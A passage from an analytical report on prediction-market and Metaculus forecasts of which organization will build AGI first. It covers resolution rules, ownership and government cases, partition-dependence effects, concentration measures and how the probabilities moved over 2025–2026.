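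A harder problem arises if researchers recognize an earlier system as AGI only after the market has paid out. The first-to-reveal market can resolve early if there is a clear winner, so its creator could pay out on B in June 2029, when researchers accept B's system as AGI. In September they also accept A's system, which has not changed since A demonstrated it in October 2028. That means A revealed AGI first, but the rules contain no procedure for reversing the payout.

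Something similar could happen with GPT-6 Astra, as Brockman suggested at its launch. If researchers agreed in 2028 that Astra was AGI, OpenAI would have a strong claim to have revealed it first, whatever its competitors had built in the meantime. This possibility makes the forecasts a less reliable guide to who will be ahead in 2028, but it is probably small because Astra falls far short of most of the tests.

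### OpenAI and Microsoft

When organizations work together, the first-to-reveal market credits whichever one clearly leads the core AI research and development. If none clearly leads, the credit goes to the partner whose answer comes first in this order:

1. OpenAI/Microsoft
2. DeepMind/Google/Alphabet
3. Anthropic
4. Meta
5. xAI or another AI initiative led by Elon Musk
6. Another specific company
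7. A government or coalition of governments
8. A university, non-profit organization or independent researcher

OpenAI and Microsoft share an answer, so the result is clear even if traders don't know which of them built AGI. But the price is less informative now that the two companies are less close. Under their April 2026 deal, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models, and OpenAI began to wind down the transfer of its frontier research to Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). Microsoft remains the largest shareholder, with a $135 billion stake. Its license to OpenAI's models is now non-exclusive and runs through 2032 however far the technology advances, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

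Sweezy (2026) reports in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that Microsoft also builds its own frontier models and is free to compete with OpenAI. The 29% for OpenAI/Microsoft in November 2025 therefore covers two developers. *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* listed them separately, and in April 2025 its 43 traders had OpenAI at 32% and Microsoft at 6%. Dividing the 29% in the same proportion would give OpenAI about 24 points and Microsoft about 5. This split is a rough guide at best, because that market was about who would be ahead at the end of 2025, but it seems better than assigning the whole 29% to OpenAI.

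If Microsoft and Anthropic built AGI together and neither clearly led, the shared answer "OpenAI/Microsoft" would win because of the list order, although OpenAI had nothing to do with it.

### Anthropic's shareholders and suppliers

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), citing the final prospectus, reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon held 14.6% of the company at the listing and Google held 13.4%. None of those shares carry votes. Anthropic's seven co-founders control the company through a single special share, held by a firm they organized. Amazon also has notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all into shares.

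Google and Amazon, both investors in Anthropic, also supply it with computing power. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Its prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

None of this changes the answer under Manifold's rules. The market's creator says that even if Meta bought Anthropic and provided the money and infrastructure, Anthropic would still win if it led the research. Minority shareholders that rent chips to Anthropic have a much weaker claim than Meta would in that example. The answer would change only if Google's researchers joined the core work and neither side clearly led, because Google is above Anthropic on the list. Amazon isn't listed by name and comes under "another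 specific company", which is below Anthropic, so it could win only by clearly leading.

Metaculus also treats Anthropic and Alphabet as separate answers, so it would make little sense to count a win for Anthropic as partly Alphabet's. Shareholdings would be a poor way to assign credit anyway. Amazon also owns roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which relays a July 2026 Financial Times report. These stakes are relevant to forecasting who will profit from AGI rather than who will build it.

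### xAI, SpaceX and companies that change hands

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, merged with xAI in 2026, and xAI became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). This doesn't affect the first-to-reveal market, because its answer covers any AI initiative that Musk leads. It would matter if he left or sold the business, because the first half of the answer names a company, while the second half depends on Musk's leadership.

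The merger is more awkward for Manifold's market on whether AGI will come from a company whose primary product involves selling a model over an API. Its rules list X.com among the companies that did not fit that description in August 2024. Traders have since pointed out that Grok, xAI's model, now has an API, and that Google counts as a Yes although its main product is search. One asked whether the resolution depends on the company's main product when AGI is announced. SpaceXAI now belongs to a company best known for rockets, so the creator's answer could determine how the market resolves.

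SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers, in August 2026. SpaceXAI and Cursor had built the model Grok 4.5 together before the purchase closed. If Grok 4.5 had been AGI, Musk's companies would have received the credit unless Cursor had clearly led the research, because their answer is listed above "another specific company".

Now that SpaceX owns Cursor, a system built mainly by Cursor's researchers would probably count for Musk as well, because the answer "another specific company" excludes subsidiaries of the companies listed by name. Anthropic would keep its own answer even if another company bought it, because the creator had already listed it by name.

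By contrast, *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* credits the buyer in an acquisition. If Google bought Anthropic and Anthropic's researchers then led the work on AGI, a holder of Anthropic shares would win in the first-to-reveal market but lose under this rule. If two listed companies merge, the rule splits the payout in proportion to their valuations at the time. A company worth $300 billion that merged with one worth $100 billion would account for 75% of the payout, even if the smaller company had done all the research.

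Researchers can also move without one company buying another. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered him a job, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him. One trader on that market wrote at the time that Microsoft would obviously be the leader in the immediate future. Altman soon returned to OpenAI, but if staff left for a new company in a similar walkout and that company led the research, the credit in the first-to-reveal market would go to "another specific company".

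### A government that pays, directs or takes over

In Manifold's market, a government wins if AGI comes from a research institution it leads. If a private company does most of the work, the company gets the credit, even if a government funds that work, for example through a large defense contract.

It is harder to determine who directs a project than who funds it. Officials might set the project's goals, guard the computers and decide when to release the system, while OpenAI's employees did the research. One could reasonably describe this project either as government-led or as carried out mainly by a private company. If the creator treated it as a collaboration without a clear leader, OpenAI would win because of its place in the list.

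If a government fully took over a laboratory such as OpenAI, two rules would conflict. The Meta example implies that researchers keep the credit when their laboratory gets a new owner, but the government answer includes laboratories that a government leads. The government rule is more specific and should probably prevail once officials run the research. Holders of OpenAI shares could still argue that OpenAI should get the credit, and the market's creator would have to decide.

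A government can also influence the race without building anything. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first time it had done so to an American company, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, wrote that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft have military contracts, and Anthropic could not have remained a leading laboratory without their data centers. Anthropic maintained that the designation covered only the use of its model Claude on military contracts, and lawyers seemed to favor that interpretation. Even under Hegseth's interpretation, the government would have hurt Anthropic's chances without improving its own under Manifold's rules.

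### A system built on someone else's weights

Some laboratories publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download the model and train it further. Suppose Meta published a model that fell just short of AGI, and a startup improved it for three months until it reached AGI, then revealed it. Meta would have done most of the training, but the startup would have made the final improvements.

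Manifold's rules don't cover this case. The rule about a lead partner applies to organizations that are partners, but the startup only downloaded a file. Read literally, the requirement that the winner achieve AGI and reveal it favors the startup, but a trader who bet on Meta could argue that Meta did the core research. The same dispute could arise if the startup rented the model over an API and added software that made it much more capable.

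The dispute would not affect the market if both organizations fell under the same answer. For example, if the startup had used a Chinese company's model instead, both would count as "another specific company". Open-weight models are the most serious gap in these attribution rules, because they don't even have an order of preference for such cases.

### What happens if nobody builds AGI by 2030

If there is no AGI by 2030, the first-to-reveal market resolves to whichever organization has made the most progress. This fallback clause affects the price more than any of the ownership cases do, because the price combines the chance of being first to AGI with the chance of being ahead at the deadline.

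Let q be the chance that someone reveals AGI before the deadline, a the chance that OpenAI/Microsoft is first if so, and b the chance that it has made the most progress if not. The price should then be:

price = q × a + (1 − q) × b

The price was 29% on 24 November 2025, with 60 traders. For q, *Will we get AGI before 2029?* offers a starting point. It also happened to stand at 29%, with 249 traders, in a copy from November 2025 or later. Its deadline is a year earlier and its definition of AGI is looser, so 30% is only a plausible value. With q at 30%, all of these combinations produce the same price of 29%:

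| Most progress, if no AGI (b) | First, if AGI arrives (a) | Reveals AGI first before 2030 (q × a) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 15% |
| 29% | 29% | 9% |
| 35% | 15% | 4.5% |

The 29% price is higher than the chance that OpenAI or Microsoft reveals AGI first by the end of 2029, because the prices of all the answers in the market add up to about 100% even if traders think AGI will probably not arrive in time. In the middle row, that chance is only 9%.

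The closer a and b are, the better the price estimates a. They may be fairly close, because the laboratory that is ahead at the end of 2029 would also be a natural candidate to have been first if AGI had arrived in 2028 or 2029. But a laboratory with excellent products might look furthest along when the creator compares what is publicly available, while one that concentrated on automating its own research might be more likely to reach AGI early. At q = 30%, a one-point change in b moves the price by 0.7 points, and a one-point change in a moves it by only 0.3. Traders who want to make money therefore have more reason to study who will look strongest at the end of 2029 than who will build AGI first.

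The mixture matters less if AGI is likely to arrive before the deadline. If q is 60%, the same values of b, from 20% to 35%, imply values of a from 35% down to 25%. Metaculus question 39058 largely avoids the problem because it runs until the end of 2075, which leaves much more time for someone to build AGI.

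## Comparing the distributions and measuring how concentrated they are

The two main first-builder questions have different favorites. Alphabet led Metaculus question 39058 in the latest available distribution, from 7 June 2026, with 78 people forecasting. OpenAI/Microsoft led Manifold's first-to-reveal market in the latest available distribution, from 24 November 2025, with 60 traders. The distributions are more than six months apart and the sites offer different lists of answers, so the raw percentages need adjusting before they can be compared.

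| Answer | Metaculus, 7 June 2026 (78 forecasters) | Manifold, 24 Nov 2025 (60 traders) | Manifold, rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, including Google DeepMind | 33.1% | 24% | 23.8% |
| Anthropic | 26.4% | 12% | 11.9% |
| OpenAI (with Microsoft on Manifold) | 21.6% | 29% | 28.8% |
| xAI or another Musk-led initiative | – | 10% | 9.9% |
| Meta | – | 6% | 6.0% |
| Government or coalition of governments | – | 9% | 8.9% |
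| University, non-profit or independent researcher | – | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| "Other" (Metaculus), "another specific company" (Manifold) | 10.5% | 10% | 9.9% |
| Two further answers, together | 8.4% | – | – |

Metaculus' summary of the question names four answers and groups the other two as "2 others", which share the remaining 8.4 points, though not necessarily equally. This Manifold market may be one of the two in which The Information found Google DeepMind ahead, so its favorite may have changed since November.

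### Making the two forecasts comparable

A percentage can be the chance that a company comes first, or the chance that it comes first if anyone succeeds. Accrue lists markets on which company's model will be the first to score 1550 in 2026 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. In June 2026, "None in 2026" stood at 63.5%, Google at 6% and OpenAI at 3.8%. That leaves a 36.5% chance that some company reaches the score. If one does, Google's chance of being first is 6 / 36.5, or about 16%, and OpenAI's is about 10%.

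None of the four named answers to question 39058 means "nobody", but one of the other two might. Even if that answer had the whole 8.4% the two share, Alphabet's chance of being first, given that somebody builds AGI, would rise only from 33.1% to 36.1%. Manifold's market has no "nobody" answer, but its fallback clause affects the price in a similar way, and rescaling can't remove that effect.

Totals other than 100% are easier to fix. Manifold's eight displayed prices add up to 100.7%, almost certainly because the site rounds seven of them to whole percentages, which can put each one off by up to half a point. Dividing every price by 1.007 corrects the total and lowers OpenAI/Microsoft from 29% to 28.8%, a negligible change.

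The comparison also requires matching answers, and only three laboratories have their own answer in both distributions as shown. The safest comparison therefore groups everyone else together, with 18.9% on Metaculus and 35.5% on Manifold. Without Microsoft's share, OpenAI would have about 24 of its 29 points on Manifold, level with Google. Manifold's traders therefore had no clear favorite among the individual laboratories, although the headline price suggests one.

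With these four groups, turning one distribution into the other would require moving about 24 percentage points of probability (half the sum of the absolute differences). The dates explain part of this gap, but it is still about 17 points when Manifold's forecast is compared with the one Metaculus' 61 forecasters gave that same month. So the Metaculus and Manifold forecasters seem to disagree, or to be answering somewhat different questions.

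In a copy of another Manifold market from about April 2026, 88 traders gave a 67% chance that AGI will come from a company selling a model over an API, such as the three leading laboratories. That is close to the 64.5% that the first-to-reveal market gave those three combined, and lower than the 81.1% that Metaculus' forecasters gave them. This suggests that Metaculus' forecasters are more confident in the three leaders than Manifold's traders are, but the evidence is weak because the API market's definition of AGI is unusable.

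### How the list of answers affects the forecast

Manifold offers five answers besides the three leading laboratories, and Metaculus offers three. Manifold's longer list might have raised its total probability for everyone outside those three laboratories, because people's probabilities for an event depend on how the possible outcomes are divided, an effect psychologists call partition dependence.

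The usual explanation is that people who know little about a question start by giving every answer the same chance, and then don't adjust far enough. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) calls this starting point an "ignorance prior". Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, yes and no, so the starting point is 1/2. Asking whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday describes the same event but suggests seven possibilities, so the starting point is 1/7.

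A market might correct this, because traders can profit by betting against prices they think are too high. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, using two experiments and two sets of field data. The Journalist's Resource reports the numbers in an article with the same title.

In the first experiment, 192 people traded claims on financial, sports and weather events. The researchers divided the possible values of each event into four ranges, then combined the two lowest for one group of traders and the two highest for another. For the temperature in Münster, Germany, traders who saw the upper ranges separately priced "20 to 23.9 degrees" at 0.354 and "above 24" at 0.496, for a total of 0.85. Traders who saw them combined as "above 20" priced that answer at 0.707. The average gap between the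 total and the combined price was 0.149 for weather, 0.229 for sports and 0.267 for finance.

In the second experiment, 456 players bet on the 2006 NBA playoffs and football World Cup over several weeks. According to Caltech, one group could bet on the Miami Heat winning 4–7 playoff games or 8–11, while another had a single range covering 4–11. Players' probabilities for the separate ranges again added up to more than those for the single range, by a median of 0.20 for basketball and 0.15 for football.

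The data from outside the laboratory are less direct but involve more experienced bettors. In 153 markets on economic statistics, run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, prices predicted the statistics adequately but leaned toward equal probabilities for every answer. In horse races from 1992 to 2001, with 6.3 million starts, bettors overestimated long shots more when fewer horses were running, as would be expected if they leaned toward giving every horse an equal chance. Sonnemann and colleagues concede that a specialized theory might explain any one of the four results, but argue that no alternative explains them all.

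Ding and Feldman repeated several older experiments with 603 Americans and mostly found the same psychological effect, though it was weaker. They found no consistent support for it in one study, where participants chose between two options instead of stating a probability. A trade is also a choice, so this is some reason for caution about applying this effect to prices, but the 2013 experiments observed trading directly.

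How much does this matter for the first-builder questions? A simple model treats each published probability as a blend of what people believe and an equal share:

published probability = (1 − w) × belief + w / N

N is the number of answers and w is the weight on equal shares. In the first experiment, two separate answers would together receive 2w/3 from the equal shares, while a combined answer would receive w/3. The average gaps therefore imply a w of about 45% for weather and 80% for finance.

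The first-builder forecasts can't contain an effect that large. If forecasters give equal shares a weight of w, each of the six Metaculus answers should get at least w/6. Two answers average just 4.2%, so w is at most about 25%. With w at 25%, forecasters' underlying belief in Alphabet would be 38.6% instead of 33.1%. On Manifold, the university answer is at 0.7%, so w is at most about 6% and the effect is almost negligible. This model may be too simple, because people could ignore the answers they find absurd and lean toward equal shares among the rest. But a smaller effect is plausible, because a trader choosing among OpenAI, Google and a university knows much more than somebody guessing the temperature in Münster.

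If that is right, Manifold's longer list explains little of the gap between 18.9% and 35.5% for everyone else. With w at 6%, equal shares would account for less than 4 of the 35.5 points. The differences in rules, traders and date are better explanations.

### When separate questions add up to more than 100%

The probabilities from Metaculus' separate questions about each type of organization still add up to more than 100% with more recent figures. The for-profit and government figures below are from Metaculus' list of 26 October 2026. The non-profit figure is from a July 2025 Metaculus page, which also has the figures for transformative AI, and the university figure is from Metaculus in about October 2024.

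| Kind of organization | First AGI, four questions | Rescaled | First transformative AI, July 2025 | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit company | 87% (129 forecasters) | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| Government | 11% (97 forecasters) | 10% | 15% | 14% |
| Non-profit | 8% | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| University | 4% (92 forecasters) | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Open-source community | – | – | 5% | 5% |
| Other | – | – | 1% | 1% |
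| Total | 110% | 100% | 106% | 100% |

A for-profit chance of 87% leaves 13% for everything else, but the other three questions add up to 23%. The mixture of dates explains at most part of this, because the answers from about October 2024 came from a single page and still added up to 113%. The categories may also overlap. OpenAI started as a non-profit and later built a for-profit business under it, so a forecaster could consider such a laboratory "part of" both kinds of corporation. In that case the answers don't have to add up to 100%, and rescaling them would be a mistake.

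Partition dependence might also contribute. A yes/no question suggests a starting point of 1/2, which is far too high for an unlikely answer. In the same simple model, four yes/no questions with a weight w on 1/2 add up to 100% + 100w%, so w would have to be 10% for the total to be 110%. Removing this pull toward 1/2 gives 91% for a for-profit company, 7% for a government, 3% for a non-profit and −1% for a university. A probability can't be negative, so the pull can't be the whole explanation. Metaculus' forecasters also sometimes give lower probabilities on yes/no questions than a constant 10% pull would allow. In October 2026, 92 of them put the chance of mind uploading before AGI at 0.5%.

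The calculation still shows that proportional rescaling isn't neutral. Dividing by 1.10 takes most of the excess from the favorite, lowering it from 87% to 79%. If the excess comes from overestimating the unlikely answers, the favorite should stay where it is or even rise. Manifold's traders gave the six company answers a combined 90% in November 2025, which also favors the higher figure. The unadjusted 87% therefore seems the better estimate.

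The two sites disagree most about universities and non-profits. Metaculus forecasters gave universities 4% and non-profits 8%, while Manifold traders gave universities, non-profits and independent researchers 0.7% combined. Some of this difference must come from the sites' rules, because Manifold lists OpenAI as a separate answer whatever its legal form.

Some sets of prices should not be rescaled. In May 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* had separate prices for four companies officially announcing that they had achieved AGI before 2027: 14% each for Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, and 12% for Google DeepMind. Eleven people had traded. All four companies could make an announcement, and the prices contain no information about the order, so dividing them by their total of 54% to get 26%, 26%, 26% and 22% would not produce a forecast of who will build AGI first. The prices also don't determine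 the chance of at least one announcement, which could be anywhere from 14%, if the announcements overlap as much as possible, to 54%, if no two of them can both happen.

### The chance that a government is first

Most of these forecasts give a government about a 10% chance of building AGI first. The Metaculus question on a government project stood at 11% in October 2026, with 97 forecasters. In 2024 it stood at 10%, with 90 forecasters, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 15%. Manifold's traders put the chance at 9% in November 2025. On question 39058, a government is either one of the two unnamed answers, with at most 8.4%, or part of the 10.5% for "Other".

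The wording of the question seems to affect forecasts less than it should. A similar Metaculus question on a "nationalized organization" had a median of 12% and a mean of 14.3% in December 2024, with 69 forecasters. A nationalized laboratory is presumably one kind of government project, so it should be less likely than a government project in general. But with groups this small, the difference between 10% and 12% doesn't mean much.

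*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a much higher estimate from a three-hour workshop in 2025 with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. Their average was 34%, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the experts 40%.

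The workshop's 34% estimate assumes that the first such system is built in the United States by 2035. If there were a 75% chance of that, the estimate would fall to about 26%, before adding the chance that another government builds it first. Such a system also isn't quite AGI by most definitions, though one that accelerated AI research tenfold might well lead to AGI quickly.

The definition of a government-led project makes a larger difference. In the workshop, a project counted if the government decided when to start and stop training and also acquired the finished model. A private company could do all the research. Manifold gives the credit to the company in that case, so the workshop's five scenarios come out differently under its rules:

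| Scenario in the workshop | Probability | Likely winner under Manifold's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Government leads a consortium of laboratories | 14% | Depends on who leads the research |
| A single private contractor builds the system | 9% | The company |
| A government laboratory builds it | 4% | Government |
| Government nationalizes a company partway through | 4% | Probably government |
| Government legally compels a company to build it | 3% | The company |

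The scenarios in which a government wins have a total probability of 8% to 22%, depending on whether the consortium counts as a government project. Multiplying by 75% to allow for the workshop's condition gives 6% to 17%, a range that includes Manifold's 9%. Much of the apparent disagreement may therefore be about what counts as a government project.

The workshop's format could also have raised its figure. Participants considered five ways for a government to lead, and people tend to judge a category more likely when its parts are listed separately, an effect called partition dependence. They also saw data on 35 earlier American innovations, sorted into categories. The share led by the government ranged from 23% for past AI developments to 78% for megaprojects. The data and discussion seem to have changed few people's minds, because final estimates stayed very close to initial ones.

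Metaculus' 11% for a government looks low beside another of its forecasts. In October 2026, a question by Anthony (2020), *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*, had 91 forecasters and a median date of 19 February 2028, more than two and a half years before the median date for AGI itself. The two forecasts could both be right if the project mostly pays private companies or starts too late to overtake them. For most purposes, 10% is a reasonable figure for a government that does the research itself. A higher figure, perhaps 20% to 30%, is reasonable for whether a government will control the project.

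### Measuring concentration

Two measures summarize how open the race looks. The top-one share is the probability of the favorite, and the top-three share is the combined probability of the three most likely answers. On Metaculus in June 2026, these were 33.1% and 81.1%. On Manifold in November 2025, they were 28.8% and 64.5% after rescaling.

Both measures ignore how the probability is divided below the cut-off. The effective number of contenders uses the whole distribution. To calculate it, square each probability, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total:

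effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

With four equally likely contenders, each squared probability is 0.0625, the total is 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If one contender has 90% and another has 10%, the total is 0.82 and the effective number is 1.2. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated an industry is.

For Metaculus in June 2026, splitting the 8.4% equally between the two unnamed answers gives:

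| Answer | Probability | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 0.331 | 0.1096 |
| Anthropic | 0.264 | 0.0697 |
| OpenAI | 0.216 | 0.0467 |
| Other | 0.105 | 0.0110 |
| First unnamed answer | 0.042 | 0.0018 |
| Second unnamed answer | 0.042 | 0.0018 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.2405 |

The effective number is 1 / 0.2405, or about 4.2, so the forecast is about as concentrated as one that gives four laboratories equal chances. If one of the unnamed answers had the whole 8.4%, the number would be 4.1, so splitting that share equally among them has little effect on the result.

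The same calculation for Manifold in November 2025, with the rescaled prices, gives:

| Answer | Probability | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI/Microsoft | 0.288 | 0.0829 |
| DeepMind/Google/Alphabet | 0.238 | 0.0568 |
| Anthropic | 0.119 | 0.0142 |
| xAI or another Musk-led initiative | 0.099 | 0.0099 |
| Another specific company | 0.099 | 0.0099 |
| Government | 0.089 | 0.0080 |
| Meta | 0.060 | 0.0036 |
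| University and others | 0.007 | 0.0000 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 1.000 | 0.1852 |

This comes to about 5.4, so the Manifold forecast looks less concentrated, though Manifold also has more answers. The effective number can't exceed the number of answers, which is six on Metaculus and eight on Manifold, and both forecasts reach slightly over two thirds of their maximum. If all answers outside the three leading laboratories are combined on both sites, the order reverses, with 3.8 for Metaculus and 3.6 for Manifold. Comparing effective numbers between questions with different lists of answers can therefore mislead. The measure works better for following one question over time, as long as its answers stay the same.

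If forecasters lean toward equal shares, their forecasts would make the race look more open than they believe it is. Correcting for this with w at 25%, the upper limit in the simple model, would lower the effective number for Metaculus from 4.2 to about 3.3. The true effect is probably smaller.

### What "Other" can hide

The calculation gives the lowest possible effective number because it treats "Other" as one contender, though it covers many organizations. The highest comes from assuming that "Other" consists of so many small contenders that their squared probabilities add up to practically zero. For Metaculus, this removes 0.0110 from the sum of squares and raises the effective number from 4.2 to 4.4. Allowing for both uncertainties, the effective number is between 4.1 and 4.4.

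The range for Manifold is wider because several of its answers cover more than one organization. If "another specific company" covers a great many companies, the effective number rises from 5.4 to 5.7. Treating governments and universities the same way raises it to 6.0. Also separating Microsoft from OpenAI, with 5 of their 29 points, raises it to 7.0. The last figure is unrealistically high, since only a few governments could plausibly build AGI. Still, it matters when a favorite shares an answer with another organization, since splitting OpenAI/Microsoft adds about as much as splitting all the other groups together.

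A residual option with probability r can add at most r² to the sum of squares, so it matters only when r is large. In a contest on Good Judgment Open about which organization's model would do best in the 2025 ARC Prize, the final crowd forecast had OpenAI at 29% and "Another organization" at 28%. The effective number could have been between 4.8 and 7.6, depending on how the 28% was divided among other organizations.

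"Another organization" won that contest. The forecasters hadn't made an obvious mistake, since they had given it almost the same probability as the favorite, but anyone who looked only at the named companies would have missed more than a quarter of the probability. On question 39058, "Other" has a probability of 10.5%, about half of OpenAI's. Dropping it and rescaling the remaining answers would be wrong, because that would raise Alphabet to 37% for no good reason.

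### Being first and dominating afterwards

A spread-out forecast means that people don't know who will build AGI first, not that several organizations will share power afterwards. Suppose four laboratories are equally likely to be first, and whoever is first will certainly dominate the world economy. The effective number of contenders is 4, but the chance that one laboratory dominates is 100%. If instead one laboratory is 90% likely to be first, but competitors catch up within weeks and nobody dominates, the effective number is 1.2 at most and the chance of domination is zero.

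The missing information is how likely each organization would be to dominate if it were first. Adding up the cases gives:

P(dominance) = sum over X of P(X first) × P(X dominates, given that X is first)

The distribution of first builders affects the sum only if some laboratories would be more likely than others to turn a lead into domination. If that probability is 5% for every laboratory, the sum is 5% whether one laboratory is the favorite or ten are equally likely to be first.

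To illustrate, suppose the chance of dominating after being first were 8% for Alphabet, which already has a huge business, 5% for OpenAI, 3% for Anthropic and 2% for everybody else. With the June 2026 probabilities, the sum is:

0.331 × 8% + 0.216 × 5% + 0.264 × 3% + 0.189 × 2% = 4.9%

Moving ten points of probability from Anthropic to Alphabet would raise the overall chance of domination by only half a point, while doubling all four chances of dominating would double it. Under these assumptions, someone worried about domination should care more about what happens after AGI than about who is ahead now.

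In June 2026, 78 forecasters on Metaculus collectively gave a 5% chance that a single AI company would dominate the world economy five years after AGI. This includes cases where the dominant company wasn't the first to build AGI, so the average chance that the first builder dominates should be at most about 5%. Even if Alphabet built AGI first in every one of those cases, its chance of dominating after being first would be only 15% (5% divided by its 33.1% chance of being first). For OpenAI it would be 23%. These figures are rough because the forecasters on the two questions may be different people with different ideas of AGI. Still, Metaculus' forecasters seem to think that winning the race is worth much less than the attention to it suggests.

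One possible reason is that they expect others to learn about the system quickly. In October 2025, 65 forecasters on another Metaculus question estimated how much time would pass between the first AGI's arrival, as historians eventually date it, and the public learning of it. Their median was 1,334 hours, or about eight weeks, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 11 days to nearly eight months. This period is different from the builder's lead over its nearest competitor, which might last for years after everyone knew about the system. But a first builder with only eight weeks of secrecy would have little time to establish itself before competitors and governments reacted.

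Governments are the largest gap in this calculation. Metaculus' 5% covers economic domination by a company, and a companion question on an AI company's military power was also at 5% in June 2026, with 65 forecasters. Neither includes a state that gains power by building AGI itself. The workshop's participants gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control a US government project if it came first. Multiplying this by their 34% chance of a government project coming first gives about a 16% chance of such control, given that the system comes from the United States by 2035.

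## Tracing how the probability moved between laboratories

The odds on Metaculus question 39058 have changed slowly. Alphabet had about a third of the probability in both 2025 and June 2026, while OpenAI stayed between 21% and 22%. Only Anthropic's share changed much, rising from about 18% to 26%, which moved it past OpenAI into second place.

The graph on a Metaculus question's live page shows the exact path of the community prediction. The figures below come from copies of web pages that archives and search indexes happened to save, and each copy shows the percentages at a single moment. Some are copies of other questions' pages, which list related questions and their current forecasts in a sidebar. News headlines on a page help to date it. The November 2025 copy, for example, has headlines from 20 November, so it dates from that day or shortly afterwards.

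### Question 39058 from 2025 to 2026

| Date of copy | Forecasters | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic | Everyone else | Where the figures appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Aug or 14 Nov 2025 | 61 | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 26.0% | Metaculus, the question's own page |
| About 20 Nov 2025 | 61 | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% | 25.6% | Metaculus, sidebar |
| Spring 2026 | 72 | 33.3% | 21.5% | 20.5% | 24.7% | An aggregator's copy |
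| 7 June 2026 | 78 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 18.9% | Metaculus, sidebar |
| 26 Oct 2026 | 98 | – | – | – | – | Metaculus, list of questions |

The earliest copy has two possible dates. November is more likely, because the other date would mean that 61 people forecast in the question's first eight days and nobody joined in the next three months.

Anthropic's probability of being first rose by 8.7 percentage points between November 2025 and June 2026. Alphabet lost 2.1 points and OpenAI lost none, so 6.7 came from everyone else. If all the other answers had lost probability in proportion to their size, Alphabet would have fallen to 31.5%, OpenAI to 19.2%, and everyone else to 22.9% rather than 18.9%. Forecasters therefore seem to have raised Anthropic's probability and also become more confident that one of the three leading laboratories would be first, from 74.4% to 81.1%.

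No public copy shows percentages after 7 June, and enough people have joined since then that the current order could be different.

### Manifold's market in 2025

Manifold had 51 traders in its first-to-reveal market on 4 April 2025, and Manifold had 60 on 24 November.

| Answer | 4 April 2025 | 24 Nov 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI/Microsoft | 31% | 29% | −2 |
| DeepMind/Google/Alphabet | 20% | 24% | +4 |
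| Anthropic | 16% | 12% | −4 |
| xAI or another Musk-led initiative | 12% | 10% | −2 |
| Another specific company | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Government | 9% | 9% | 0 |
| Meta | 1.2% | 6% | +4.8 |
| University and others | 0.9% | 0.7% | −0.2 |

Meta had the largest change. Because the prices have to add up to about 100%, buying Meta also pushes every other answer down. If Meta's rise had reduced the others in proportion, OpenAI/Microsoft would have fallen to 29.5% without anyone betting against it. That accounts for most of its two-point fall, so there is little reason to think traders had lost confidence in OpenAI. Anthropic fell below the 15.2% that this effect would have produced, and Google rose, so those two changes must have had other causes.

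Anthropic's fall on Manifold is consistent with its rise on Metaculus, because the Manifold series ends the same week the Metaculus rise begins. One trader who bet Ṁ50 against OpenAI before April 2025 complained that people favored OpenAI for no reason while Anthropic was hiring away its staff. Anthropic's price then fell by a quarter by November.

Older forecasts exist only for types of organization. In about October 2024, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that a for-profit corporation would build the first AGI at 89%, and the chance that a government project would at 10%. Two years later, the for-profit figure was 87% (129 forecasters) and the government figure was 11% (97 forecasters). Changes this small could easily be noise. Metaculus' list shows that its six-way question on transformative AI had 104 forecasters on 20 June 2026, but gives no percentages for it.

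### New forecasters or changed minds

A published percentage can move because earlier forecasters changed their minds, because new forecasters had different views, or because people came to expect AGI sooner or later than before. The last cause is easy to overlook because it can change the odds even if nobody changes their mind about which laboratory would win in any particular year.

The number of forecasters helps somewhat to distinguish the effect of new forecasters from that of existing ones changing their minds. It was 61 in both of the earliest copies, so the half-point movements between them probably came from people changing their forecasts. At least 17 people joined between November 2025 and June 2026. Under Metaculus' recency weighting, forecasts made after November held at least about 68% of the total weight by June, assuming all the older ones were still active.

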